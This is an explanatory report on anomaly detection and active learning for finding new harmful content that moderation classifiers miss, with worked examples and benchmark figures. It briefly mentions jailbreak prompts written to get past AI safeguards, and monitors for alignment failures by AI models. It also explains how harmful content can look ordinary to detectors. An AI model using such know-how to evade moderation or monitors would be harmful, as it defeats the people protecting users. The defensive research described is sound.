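# Anomaly Detection for Finding New Kinds of Harmful Content

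## What counts as new harmful content and why classifiers miss it

Content moderation means finding material that breaks a service's rules and deciding what to do about it. Social networks, marketplaces and AI chatbot companies handle far more posts, images and messages than people could review, so software sorts them first. Much of that software consists of classifiers, which are models trained on examples that people have labelled. A classifier scores new content for the harms in those labels. Researchers also call it a guard model or a safety classifier.

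A classifier is trained on harms that people have already thought of and collected examples of, so it may give a low score to a harm outside that collection. Anomaly detection is one way to look for the harms it misses, and it needs no examples of them. An anomaly detector compares each item with reference data, meaning content that its operators treat as ordinary, and gives the item a higher anomaly score the less it resembles that data. People then look at the highest-scoring items. Whether they find new harms or mostly odd but harmless posts depends a good deal on what "new" means.

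### How a classifier scores an item

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual way to build a safety classifier. Staff curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a written policy, then train the model on the labels. The policy text itself isn't used in training. The classifier learns what the unsafe examples have in common and what separates them from the safe ones. Engineers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

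OpenAI's free moderation service scores content in 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illicit acts. Each score is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. A frame from a war film, for example, scores above 0.8 for violence. The developer then decides whether to block the image, send it to a reviewer or do nothing.

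None of the 13 scores measures harm outside the listed categories. The hate and harassment categories also cover only text, so an image sent without text scores 0 for hate whatever it depicts. A low score can therefore mean either that the content is harmless or that the categories don't cover it.

Some newer models take the written policy as input alongside the content, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is one such model, and the company recommends it for emerging harms and for risks with few examples. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the policy-based model is too slow and expensive to run on everything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small classifiers first and sends the larger model only the content they select. Content that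 resembles none of the chosen areas may never reach the larger model. Someone also has to write the policy, and although a developer could try a catch-all rule against anything harmful, OpenAI's published tests used policies for harms it had already defined.

### Three senses of "new"

Suppose a shopping site bans fake reviews, and somebody writes a new one. The review is an unseen item of a known kind of harm, which classifiers are designed to detect.

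The same situation arises, with far more at stake, for images of child sexual abuse. Services check uploads against lists of known files with perceptual hash matching. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that the software compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known material, and that this works even after somebody has resized or compressed the file. An unlisted image has no fingerprint to match, so services add a classifier. OpenAI released one in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. At one early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

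The classifier misses content even in categories it was trained to detect. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The cause is not yet known, but the gap shows that a classifier can work much worse on some of the content in a known category, even with plenty of labeled examples.

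A known harm can also take a new form, such as, in a mild case, an insult spelled out in emoji. The Oxford Internet Institute's account of *Hatemoji*, a set of 3,930 test cases by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, reports that moderation systems of the time, including Google's widely used Perspective API, struggled with even simple emoji-based hate. Those systems are old now, but the problem remains. *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (Lang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that harmful memes follow breaking news, so new ones are often unlike anything in the training data, and that labelling them takes time the platform doesn't have. Coded words change too. Religion News Service's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (2026) describes a team that tracks antisemitic terms through what it calls their life cycle. Detectors for jailbreaks, which are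 prompts written to get past an AI model's safeguards, also become less effective if nobody updates them.

Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies, of which only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate, the kind that works through sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language. Lang and colleagues built a system that detects harmful memes without any labelled examples, using a large multimodal model, which handles images and text together. The system learns from the blatant memes in an unlabelled collection and uses what it learns to identify the subtle ones, and it outperformed methods that rely on labels. However, it still looks for a kind of harm that people have already named.

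Other kinds of harm are not in any policy yet. For example, a video-game forum might have rules against insults and spam when someone releases a program that lets players see through walls. The program ruins the game for everyone else, but the posts offering it are polite and on topic. No rule covers them, and a classifier for insults and spam has no score for this kind of harm.

| What is new | File-matching list | Classifier | Anomaly detector |
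|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen item of a known kind (a fresh fake review) | Misses it, unless it is an altered copy of a listed file | The right tool, with gaps | Weak, since the item may resemble a great deal of ordinary content |
| Known harm in a new form (an insult in emoji) | Misses it | Uneven; depends on how far the new form resembles the labelled examples | Can flag it if the form is unusual |
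| Harm that no policy names (game cheats on a forum with no rule on them) | Misses it | Flags it only by accident | Can flag it if it is unusual, but can't tell that it is harmful |

Some content could fit more than one row. A page of hatred towards data miners, a real example from the research, could be a new form of hate or a new kind of harm. Under OpenAI's current definitions it would count as harassment, because the hate category covers only protected groups. With a narrower list of categories, it might not fit any of them.

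### Confident mistakes

A classifier that meets a new harm may give a wrong answer with a confident score. This is worse than a score near 0.5, which would at least give its operators a hint of the problem. Such an item is called an unknown unknown. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) brought the term to this field, borrowing it from Donald Rumsfeld. The paper dealt with a system that looked for hate speech on web pages so that advertisers could avoid it.

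Random sampling is a slow way to find the hate speech a classifier misses, because fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain any. The paper illustrates this with a classifier that is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages. (It prints "95% error rate", but its calculations only work for 95% accuracy.) A random sample of 20,000 pages contains about 20 hateful ones, and the classifier misses one. Reviewers must therefore read about 20,000 pages to find a single miss, and they will also see about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged. Uncertainty sampling, which sends reviewers the items the classifier is least sure about, shortens the search but passes over mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence.

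Attenberg and colleagues paid people recruited online to find web pages that the classifier got wrong. Workers submitted addresses they thought would fool it and earned up to 50 cents for each success, with higher payments when the classifier had been more confident. For hate speech, 27% of submissions were real errors, compared with 9% of pages in a standard check that sampled evenly across confidence scores. For adult content, it was 25% compared with 16%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had passed as benign with 100% confidence. These percentages compare the two search methods but don't estimate how many errors exist, because workers could search anywhere on the web.

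The errors the workers found also followed patterns. A new model trained on them could learn to classify them, which would be hard if they were unrelated, but it did poorly on the errors from the standard check. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) offers a possible explanation, tracing many unknown unknowns to training data that doesn't represent the data the model is later used on. Its example is a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may learn to use only colour and then label white dogs as cats with high confidence. One gap in the training data can therefore cause many similar errors, and finding one of them can help a reviewer find the others.

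Whether an anomaly detector would notice the white dog depends on which features it measures. White animals and dogs are both common in that collection, and only the combination is new. A detector that measured only colour would not flag it, while one that also measured the shape of the nose might. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that their own search method requires features that can characterise the mistakes, since without them no method can do better than blind search.

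### Anomalies, outliers and novelties

Most current detectors get their features from an embedding, which represents each item as a list of numbers so that similar items lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If one review is at (0.9, 0.1) and another is at (0.8, 0.2), they are 0.14 apart. A recipe at (0.1, 0.9) is 1.13 away from the first review, so it would stand out among reviews.

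Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022) observe in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* that some researchers use the terms anomaly, outlier, novelty and out-of-distribution interchangeably, while others distinguish them. They use horses to illustrate the differences. If horses are the normal data, a zebra is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A Falabella, a very small breed of horse, is an outlier because it belongs to the normal distribution but is improbable there. A new breed is a novelty because the normal distribution has grown. In their strict sense, out-of-distribution detection starts with a model trained on several labelled classes and looks for items that belong to none of them, such as a flower shown to an animal classifier. In wider use, out-of-distribution means unlike the data on which a model was trained or fitted, and in-distribution means the opposite.

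The loose usage matters little to moderators, because a harmful post is equally worth finding whichever of the four it is. Novelties still deserve some attention, because new slang, products and films keep arriving, and most are new varieties of normal content, like a new breed of horse.

Hojjati and colleagues also distinguish anomaly detection from ordinary binary classification. A binary classifier learns a boundary between two labelled groups, while an anomaly detector learns the boundary of the normal group and treats everything outside it as suspicious, so it can flag a harm that nobody has described.

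### Unusual and harmful are different things

A post can be unusual, harmful, both, or neither. The table gives an example of each case, with counts for an invented review site that has 1,000,000 posts.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A typical review (979,000 posts) | A fake review worded like a real one (600 posts) |
| Unusual | A review in verse (20,000 posts) | A scam link hidden in a string of symbols (400 posts) |

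Anomaly detection can find the 400 posts at the bottom right, but it isn't a useful way to find the 600 above them. Those 600 have low anomaly scores by definition and are mixed in with 979,000 harmless posts. A moderator who lowered the threshold far enough to include them would find about one harmful post in every 1,600 added. Picking posts at random from the whole site would do better, at one in 1,000.

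Harmful content can look ordinary to an anomaly detector for more than one reason. Some of it combines ordinary parts. Lang and colleagues, for example, discuss a meme that attacks Muslims by pairing a picture of a pregnant woman with the single word "bomb". Other harmful content is common, and if some of the reference data is already harmful, the detector may treat similar content as normal.

Whether content looks ordinary also depends on whether it is judged alone or as part of a group. Fifty bland five-star reviews posted for one product within an hour may look abnormal as a group even if each review looks normal. Hojjati and colleagues call this a collective anomaly, and a detector can find it only by scoring groups of items.

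### The basic measures

Suppose the detector on the invented site flags all 20,400 unusual posts and nothing else.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all content that is harmful in the sense being studied | 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts, or 0.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | 400 of 20,400, or about 2% |
| Recall | Share of harmful items that are flagged | 400 of 1,000, or 40% |
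| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that are flagged | 20,000 of 999,000, or about 2% |
| Coverage | Share of distinct new kinds of harm of which at least one example is found | 7 of 10 new kinds, or 70% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | 0.69, if scores are in random order within the ordinary group and within the unusual group |

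In these terms, the 61.3% for OpenAI's image classifier is recall. The 72% from OpenAI's partner is close to precision, but it covers only high-confidence flags and counts only new material.

Recall and coverage can differ because a method can find many harmful posts but few kinds of harm. If 390 of the 400 harmful posts found were copies of one scam, recall would still be 40%, but the posts would include at most 11 kinds of harm. Coverage usually matters more to someone looking for new harms, but it is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the kinds still missing.

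Precision depends on the base rate, while recall, the false positive rate and AUROC don't have to. If harm were ten times rarer on the same site and the detector kept the same recall and false positive rate, AUROC would stay at 0.69, but precision would drop from 2% to 0.2%, with about 20,060 posts flagged and 40 of them harmful. Because harm is rare in real traffic, a detector with a respectable AUROC can still produce a review queue in which almost every post is harmless.

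## What uncertainty-based active learning finds and misses

The usual way to fix a classifier is to label more content and retrain it. People can label only a small fraction of what users post, so the choice of items matters. In active learning, software uses the current classifier to choose the unlabelled items whose labels should improve it fastest. The best-known version, uncertainty sampling, picks the items for which the classifier's predictions are least certain. This can greatly reduce the labelling needed for harms that the classifier already partly detects, but for harms that the existing labels don't cover, it can do worse than choosing posts at random.

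### The loop

The basic loop dates from Lewis and Gale (1994), who tried it on news headlines at AT&T Bell Laboratories and described it in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. It has five steps:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Score every unlabelled item.
3. Pick a small batch of items whose scores lie closest to 0.5.
4. Have a person label the batch.
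5. Train a new classifier on all the labels so far, then go back to step 2.

Their version took half of each batch from texts scoring just above 0.5 and half from texts scoring just below, so that copies of one text would rarely fill more than half the batch.

Random selection does badly here because texts in the class of interest are rare. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the class, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none. Another option is to label the texts with the highest scores, which Lewis and Gale call relevance sampling. This finds members of the class, but many resemble one another, and the method works less well as the classifier improves.

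Lewis and Gale compared the methods on 319,463 Associated Press headlines and ten topics, each covering between 0.07% and 0.49% of the headlines. Every run began with three examples of the topic. Uncertainty and relevance sampling then added 996 more labels, four at a time, while random sampling added sets of many sizes, up to all the remaining headlines. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For stories about Burma, uncertainty sampling reached an F1 of 0.65 and relevance sampling 0.20. In most cases random sampling needed 100,000 labels or more to match uncertainty sampling's results with fewer than 1,000, and in some it needed 500 times as many.

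On six of the ten topics, classifiers trained on 999 well-chosen labels beat those trained on the full set of 319,463. Lewis and Gale suspect that the full set produced worse results than it should have because their method of choosing words as features worked poorly with large training sets.

When the three starting headlines were unlike the rest of their topic, the loop also took a long time to find any more. Someone looking for a harm that nobody has thought of is in a worse position, because they have no examples to start from.

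### How OpenAI chose what to label

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a much larger loop in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They used it to build an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation service. That version had eight categories, compared with 13 today. Five were broad (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three covered the most severe forms of sexual content, hate and violence.

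Each round began with a large random draw from production traffic, meaning text from real use of OpenAI's products. Software masked personal information, and the latest classifier scored every item. Three ways of choosing items then ran in parallel:

- Random sampling took some items whatever their scores, so that part of the training data still resembled real traffic.
- Threshold sampling chose at random among items that scored above a set level in a category.
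- Uncertainty sampling took the items whose score for a category was closest to 0.5.

The team pooled the results and reweighted them by metadata, making each group's weight proportional to the square root of its sample count. A group of 10,000 items would then get ten times the weight of a group of 100, rather than a hundred times. The team also changed the mixture over time, depending on which categories most needed work.

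The test started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran for three rounds. In each round, the current classifier scored 500,000 production items, and the mixed selection method chose about 2,000 of them for labelling. A parallel run chose items purely at random. About 40% of the items chosen by the mixed method were undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

| Category | Share of random items | Share of items from the mixture | Gain |
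|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 times |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 times |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 times |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 times |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 times |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 times |

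The random column gives the base rates, but the small ones are rough. Random sampling chose only about 6,000 items over the three rounds, and 0.03% of 6,000 is about two items, so the 22.3-fold gain is the least certain in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Markov and colleagues report base rates in sampled user prompts of 0.04% for self-harm and 0.017% for threatening hate, about half the figures above. The overall result is more reliable because it rests on roughly 200 undesired items from the random sample and 2,400 from the mixture.

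The experiment compared the whole mixture with random sampling and did not test the three methods separately, so these numbers don't show how much uncertainty sampling contributed. Threshold sampling, which is close to what Lewis and Gale called relevance sampling, may account for much of the gain, because items that already score high for violence are more likely to be violent. After three rounds, the mixture had also improved classifier performance in every category more than random sampling had, so the extra harmful items were useful for training, whichever method found them.

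All the gains are in the eight categories, and an item with a harm outside them would have counted as safe. Threshold and uncertainty sampling both select items by their category scores, so only random sampling gives every item a chance regardless of its score, and that chance is small. If a third of each batch, about 670 items, came from random sampling and one item in 10,000 contained some new harm, one example would turn up about every 15 rounds, and the labeller would still have to notice that something was wrong.

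Active learning needed synthetic data even for harms that already had a named category. Markov and colleagues couldn't easily find public data on self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so they used GPT-3 to write the first examples. They used it again for some subcategories that still had very few examples after several rounds. Generating examples this way works only for a harm that somebody can describe in a prompt.

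The quality checks had a similar limit. For each category, auditors looked at ten items that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 0.5. They would not catch a harmful item that a labeller had marked as acceptable and the classifier had given a low score.

### A new harm with an ordinary score

A small example shows how a harm can slip past the loop. Take the video-game forum whose rules cover insults and spam but not cheating programs. Suppose its abuse classifier has two features available for each post. The feature x1 measures abusive vocabulary on a scale from 0 to 1, and x2 counts technical terms connected with cheating programs. None of the labelled posts contained any of those terms. The trained classifier computes

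score = sigmoid(6·x1 − 4), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The feature x2 doesn't appear because its weight is zero. Training changes each weight by an amount that depends on (score − label) × feature value, added up over the labelled posts. Because x2 is 0 in every labelled post, the sum for x2 is always 0, and its weight stays at its starting value, which is also 0.

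| Post | x1 | x2 | Score | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly chat | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Sarcastic complaint | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Borderline insult | 0.7 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Open abuse | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Polite offer of a cheating program | 0 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The offer of a cheating program gets the same score as friendly chat. Uncertainty sampling would choose the borderline insult first, then the complaint, then the open abuse. It would reach the cheating program only when the other remaining posts were all friendly chat. Threshold sampling would miss it too. Further rounds don't help, because each adds more posts with x2 = 0 and leaves the weight on x2 unchanged.

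A different formula for uncertainty doesn't change the ranking here. *Multi-task Learning with Active Learning for Arabic Offensive Speech Detection* (2025) uses entropy, which for a two-label classifier that gives a score of p is −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p). Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. The borderline insult still ranks above the cheating program, with an entropy of 0.99 compared to 0.13.

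Suppose a moderator happens to see the post, and the forum decides to count such offers as harmful. One training step on that label, with a step size of 0.05, moves the weight on x2 from 0 to about 0.49. The same post then scores 0.72. A milder offer with x2 = 8 scores 0.49, so uncertainty sampling ranks it first for labeling. The loop can quickly map out a new harm once somebody has supplied an example.

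Finding the first harmful example usually takes far more labels than locating the boundary afterwards. If posts lie along a line from 0 to 1 and the harmful ones occupy a stretch 0.001 wide, random labelling needs about 1,000 labels on average to hit that stretch. A reviewer can then place each edge to within 0.0001 with about 14 more labels, by repeatedly labelling a post midway between a known harmful post and a known harmless one.

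For this reason, it can be worthwhile to have people search for first examples instead of waiting for software to select them. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) compared ways to use human effort on extremely rare classes. They worked on keeping advertisements away from hate speech and pornography, and Attenberg later worked on the same problem with paid searchers.

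Real classifiers have many more features, and a new harm usually shares some of them with known harms. Its score could be anywhere, including near 0.5, so uncertainty sampling will find some new harms, but not reliably.

### Ensembles, diversity and clusters

Researchers have known about this weakness for decades and have tried to fix it within active learning. One approach is to train several classifiers, called an ensemble, and label the items on which they disagree. Lewis and Gale describe an early version, query by committee, which draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the existing labels and selects an item for labeling whenever the two classify it differently.

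In principle this would solve the forum's problem. The labels contain no information about x2, so a classifier that gives x2 a weight of 0.6 fits them exactly as well as one that gives it a weight of 0. The two classifiers would score the cheating program at 0.88 and 0.02, and the program would go to a reviewer because the scores disagree.

In practice, it is hard to sample at random from every classifier that fits the labels, so teams usually train a handful of similar models on the same data. If all of them start with no weight on x2, or if training pushes unused weights towards zero, they will all score the post at 0.02, and the ensemble can miss an unseen harm. To test monitors on unseen harms, researchers have to keep some harms out of training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) does so with seven sets of conversations, each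 showing a different kind of failure by an AI model.

Diversity sampling relies less on the classifier's scores and tries to cover the whole range of content. A common form, core-set selection, repeatedly picks the item farthest from everything already chosen. On the forum it would pick the cheating program almost at once, since that post is at least 10 units from the others, which are all within 1 unit of each other. This method is close to anomaly detection and shares its drawbacks. On a real site it would also pick many odd but harmless posts, and it finds the cheating program here only because it measures x2.

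Other forms of diversity sampling group the items into clusters and take some from each. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, warn that active learning can miss entire clusters of relevant documents because it concentrates on the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one label to the other. They restrict sampling to a subset rich in relevant documents, so a team using their method needs some idea of what those documents look like.

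*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a proof of the problem using data that lie along a line. The classifier can only choose a cut-off, labelling everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive. Two large groups at the ends together contain 90% of the data. Two small groups lie between the large ones and contain 5% each, and the small group next to the large negative group is positive.

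A small random sample will probably contain only items from the two ends, so the first cut-off falls near the middle, in the other small group. Uncertainty sampling then keeps selecting items close to that cut-off for labelling, so it never samples the positive group beside the negatives. Even with unlimited labels, it settles on a classifier with 5% error when one with 2.5% was available.

Their alternative begins by arranging all the unlabelled items into a tree of clusters, with one cluster at the top that divides into smaller and smaller ones. The algorithm labels random items from the top cluster. If the labels are mixed, it splits the cluster and samples from the parts. It chooses where to sample next in proportion to

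(share of all items in the cluster) × (highest plausible error if every item there gets the majority label).

A large cluster with mixed labels therefore receives most of the attention. A cluster with uniform labels receives less, but always some, because a few labels can't rule out exceptions.

Dasgupta and Hsu tested this on 43,500 space-shuttle readings from seven classes, the rarest of which made up 0.014% of the data, or about six readings. Random sampling needed more than 8,000 labels to find at least one example of every class, while the cluster method needed 880. In moderation terms, this is a test of coverage, and needing only about a ninth as many labels is impressive.

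This result probably won't carry over fully to harmful content. The clusters helped because they lined up with the classes. Dasgupta and Hsu got poor clusters when they grouped newsgroup posts by raw word counts, and had to try other ways of representing the text. A harmful post worded like an ordinary one would sit inside a huge cluster of harmless posts, where the algorithm samples less as it collects more harmless labels. Also, the labeller in the shuttle test could name all seven classes on sight, but a moderator may not recognise a new harm.

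### Tests on abusive and unsafe content

Tests on abusive language confirm that uncertainty sampling works well for known harms. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, used comments from Wikipedia editors and posts from Twitter that people had already labelled. They built pools of 20,000 items in which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive, hid the labels, and revealed each one only when the active learning loop selected that item. With a small pretrained language model, uncertainty sampling needed 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of the F1 score from training on all 20,000.

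Uncertainty-based active learning beat random sampling in every pool, and by more when abuse was rarer. On Wikipedia comments with 5% abuse, a model trained on at most 2,000 chosen labels reached an F1 of 0.855, compared with 0.807 for one trained on all 20,000. Kirk and colleagues found that the method picked out abusive items, which brought the training data closer to an even balance of abusive and non-abusive examples. Core-set selection and a clustering method, which they also tried, eventually reached high scores but learned more slowly.

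That ranking applies to finding more examples of a harm that the labels already cover. Kirk and colleagues note that the abuse in both collections was mostly explicit and that they had reduced it to a single yes-or-no label. Labeling unfamiliar content to explore it does little to improve a method's score in such a test, because there is no new kind of harm to find.

The starting examples mattered again. When runs began with 20 random items, a third failed at 10% abuse and all failed at 5%, because the first batch didn't contain both abusive and non-abusive examples. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using a list of 652 offensive words to help choose the first 20. At the setting they used, the list missed 72% of the abusive Wikipedia comments but still supplied enough examples to start active learning. A harm without telltale words would need another method for choosing the starting examples.

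*ALTO* (2026), a collection of gender-based online abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, used diversity sampling for that purpose. It selected the first 50 to 100 items in each language by clustering, without uncertainty scores. Later batches combined uncertainty with diversity and used all the labels collected so far. This order makes sense because a classifier's uncertainty scores are of little use until it has been trained on some varied examples.

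Google has combined clustering and uncertainty in another way to detect unsafe advertisements. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) give a large language model a written description of the target, such as clickbait, and have it label a large set of advertisements. Software then clusters the "clickbait" and "benign" advertisements separately. Where two clusters overlap, it finds pairs of similar advertisements with opposite labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover a wider range of advertisements.

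Krause and Chang compared models trained on 250 to 450 expert labels with models trained on about 100,000 labels from paid crowd workers. They measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Switching from crowd to expert labels raised the kappa of the larger of two models from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. The smaller model's kappa barely changed.

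The comparison mixes two improvements, because the new labels were both better chosen and more accurate. Crowd workers' labels had a kappa of only 0.59 and 0.41 with the experts' labels, so some of the gain must come from using experts, regardless of which examples they labeled. The method also selects examples only where the two labels overlap, so experts won't see a new kind of unsafe advertisement if the first model confidently classifies it as benign and nothing similar has the opposite label.

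A different system at Google doesn't depend on uncertainty to find rare examples. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, look for advertisements that become offensive next to a particular search, such as one for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone searching for a graduation dress for an eight-year-old. They link advertisements with similar images and landing pages, then spread the "offensive" label from known cases to the advertisements linked to them. This can find a harmful advertisement that the classifier scores as safe, if it resembles a known one. In a live test, the full system cut offensive pairings by more than 80% at the same false positive rate. The system also included a much stronger model for training, so the linking method accounts for only part of the reduction.

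The least favourable recent result for active learning comes from Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. They trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German comments on TikTok and compared random sampling with four kinds of active learning, two based on uncertainty and two on diversity. None reliably beat random sampling. The best of them, entropy, did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but by very little.

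The likely reason is that a language model had already reduced 277,902 comments to the 25,974 about immigration, and around 22% of those were hostile, which is common enough for random sampling to work well. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for unfiltered content, where harm is much rarer. A filter like this also removes everything outside the chosen topic before active learning begins, so active learning cannot find new harms there.

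They also found that cheap labels from language models can undermine uncertainty sampling. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole filtered set for $28, while 530 human labels cost $44. The larger set produced better classifiers on three of the four base models tested, but those classifiers were more confident when they were wrong. Confidence was above 0.9 for 2% to 14% of errors with human labels, 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2, and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. A team that uses model-generated labels and sends only low-confidence items to reviewers would therefore catch a smaller share of its classifier's mistakes than it would with human labels, even on a harm that the classifier was trained to detect.

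## Scoring how unusual a piece of content is

Building an anomaly detector requires choosing reference data, a way of turning each item into numbers, and a formula for how far those numbers lie from the reference data. Most research focuses on the formula, but in the benchmarks below, the way of representing text usually makes a bigger difference. The reference data determine what a high score means.

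### Choosing the reference data

A video-game forum might have 50,000 posts labelled for its classifier, three million unlabelled posts from the past month, and 20,000 posts that moderators have read and found safe. It could use any of these sets as reference data, and each would produce a different list of unusual posts.

If the forum uses the labelled posts, a high score means that a post is unlike anything the classifier learned from. This is a good way to find posts the classifier may be confidently wrong about. Insults like the labelled ones get low anomaly scores, which doesn't matter because the classifier already catches them. But the labels go out of date. When a new game comes out, every post about it may look unusual until somebody labels some.

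If the reference data is recent traffic, a high score means that a post is currently rare on the forum. Posts about the new game stop looking unusual within days, which saves reviewers a lot of time, but so does any new harm that spreads quickly. If sellers post 2,000 offers of a cheating program in a month, the next offer will resemble many recent posts and get a low score. Recent traffic therefore works best for finding harms that are still rare.

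Comparing new posts with the vetted ones comes closest to what moderators want, because a high score then means that a post is unlike anything people have checked and found safe. Known and new harms can both score highly, so the forum would first remove whatever its classifier already flags. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, as does Trust The Typical, a detector fitted only to safe text. However, people have to do the vetting, and harmless content of a kind they never vetted will look suspicious.

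Undetected harm in the reference data lowers the scores of similar items. A single scam among three million posts makes little difference to most scores, but fifty near-copies are a bigger problem because every new copy then has close neighbours. Removing near-duplicates before fitting the detector helps, and so does using traffic from before the harm is likely to have started. Removing everything the classifier flags takes out only known harms. A detector that scores posts already in its reference data must leave each post out of its own comparison, or every post will be at distance zero from its nearest neighbour.

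### Turning content into numbers

The oldest method counts words. A common version, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a post by log(N/n), where N is the number of posts and n is the number that contain the word. In a million posts, a word found in half of them gets a weight of 0.69 per use, and a word found in ten posts gets 11.5. A new code name for a drug would therefore get a high weight, but so would a typo. Word counts also ignore word order and treat synonyms as unrelated.

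*A Lightweight Yet Robust Approach to Textual Anomaly Detection* (Barrett, Kingan and colleagues, 2022) uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers, such as word counts, by multiplying two smaller tables. Texts that the approximation fits badly are candidates for review. The method matched deep neural networks and still worked when anomalies were very rare. Barrett and colleagues argue that hate speech suits anomaly detection because it is rare and its themes vary so much that it "better fits the definition of an anomaly than a class". The hate speech benchmarks described below gave much less encouraging results.

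Embeddings can place two posts close together even if they share no words. Early ones such as GloVe give each word a fixed list of numbers, so "bank" has the same numbers in a post about rivers as in one about money. BERT and later language models adjust the numbers to the surrounding words. These models produce a list for every token (a word or part of a word), and software has to reduce them to one list for the whole text, either by averaging them or by using only the last token's list, which reflects everything before it. Xiao and Fan (2026) found in *Text-ADBench* that using the last token's list usually gave better results. Averaging may dilute a single odd phrase in a long text.

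A third option is to use a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at a middle layer while processing text. Meta's LLaMA3-8B computes 4,096 of them per token at each layer. Activations may contain information about harm that a general-purpose embedding leaves out, but obtaining them requires access to the model's internals and running the full model on every item.

A detector can detect only differences that its representation measures, whichever of the scores below it uses. The white dog mistaken for a cat is an example of this limit.

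### The main scores

In the table, x is the list of numbers for a new item, m is the average of the reference data, and S is its covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

| Score | Formula | When it is high | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Distance from x to the k-th closest reference item | Few reference items are nearby | Stores and searches all the reference data |
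| Mahalanobis distance | √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)) | x differs from the average in a way that reference items rarely do | Estimates and inverts one large matrix |
| Gaussian mixture | −log Σ wⱼ N(x; mⱼ, Sⱼ) | x lies outside every cloud of reference items | Repeated passes to fit the clouds, then cheap |
| One-class SVM | ρ − Σ αᵢ exp(−γ·(distance from x to xᵢ)²) | x lies outside a boundary around the reference data | Slow to train on large collections |
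| Isolation forest | 2^(−h/c) | A few random cuts separate x from the rest | Low |
| Perplexity | exp(−average log probability per token) | A language model finds the text hard to predict | One run of a language model per item |
| Reconstruction error | Squared distance between x and its reconstruction | Compressing x loses a lot of information | Fits a compressor, then cheap |

The nearest-neighbour score, often called kNN, needs no training and makes few assumptions about the data. Xiao and Fan use three neighbours (k = 3). With a larger k, a few stray harmful items in the reference set are less likely to make a new harmful item look normal, but a small group of harmless posts on a niche subject will look more unusual. With 165,000 reference items of 4,096 numbers each, an exact search takes about 680 million multiplications per new item, so large services use approximate search.

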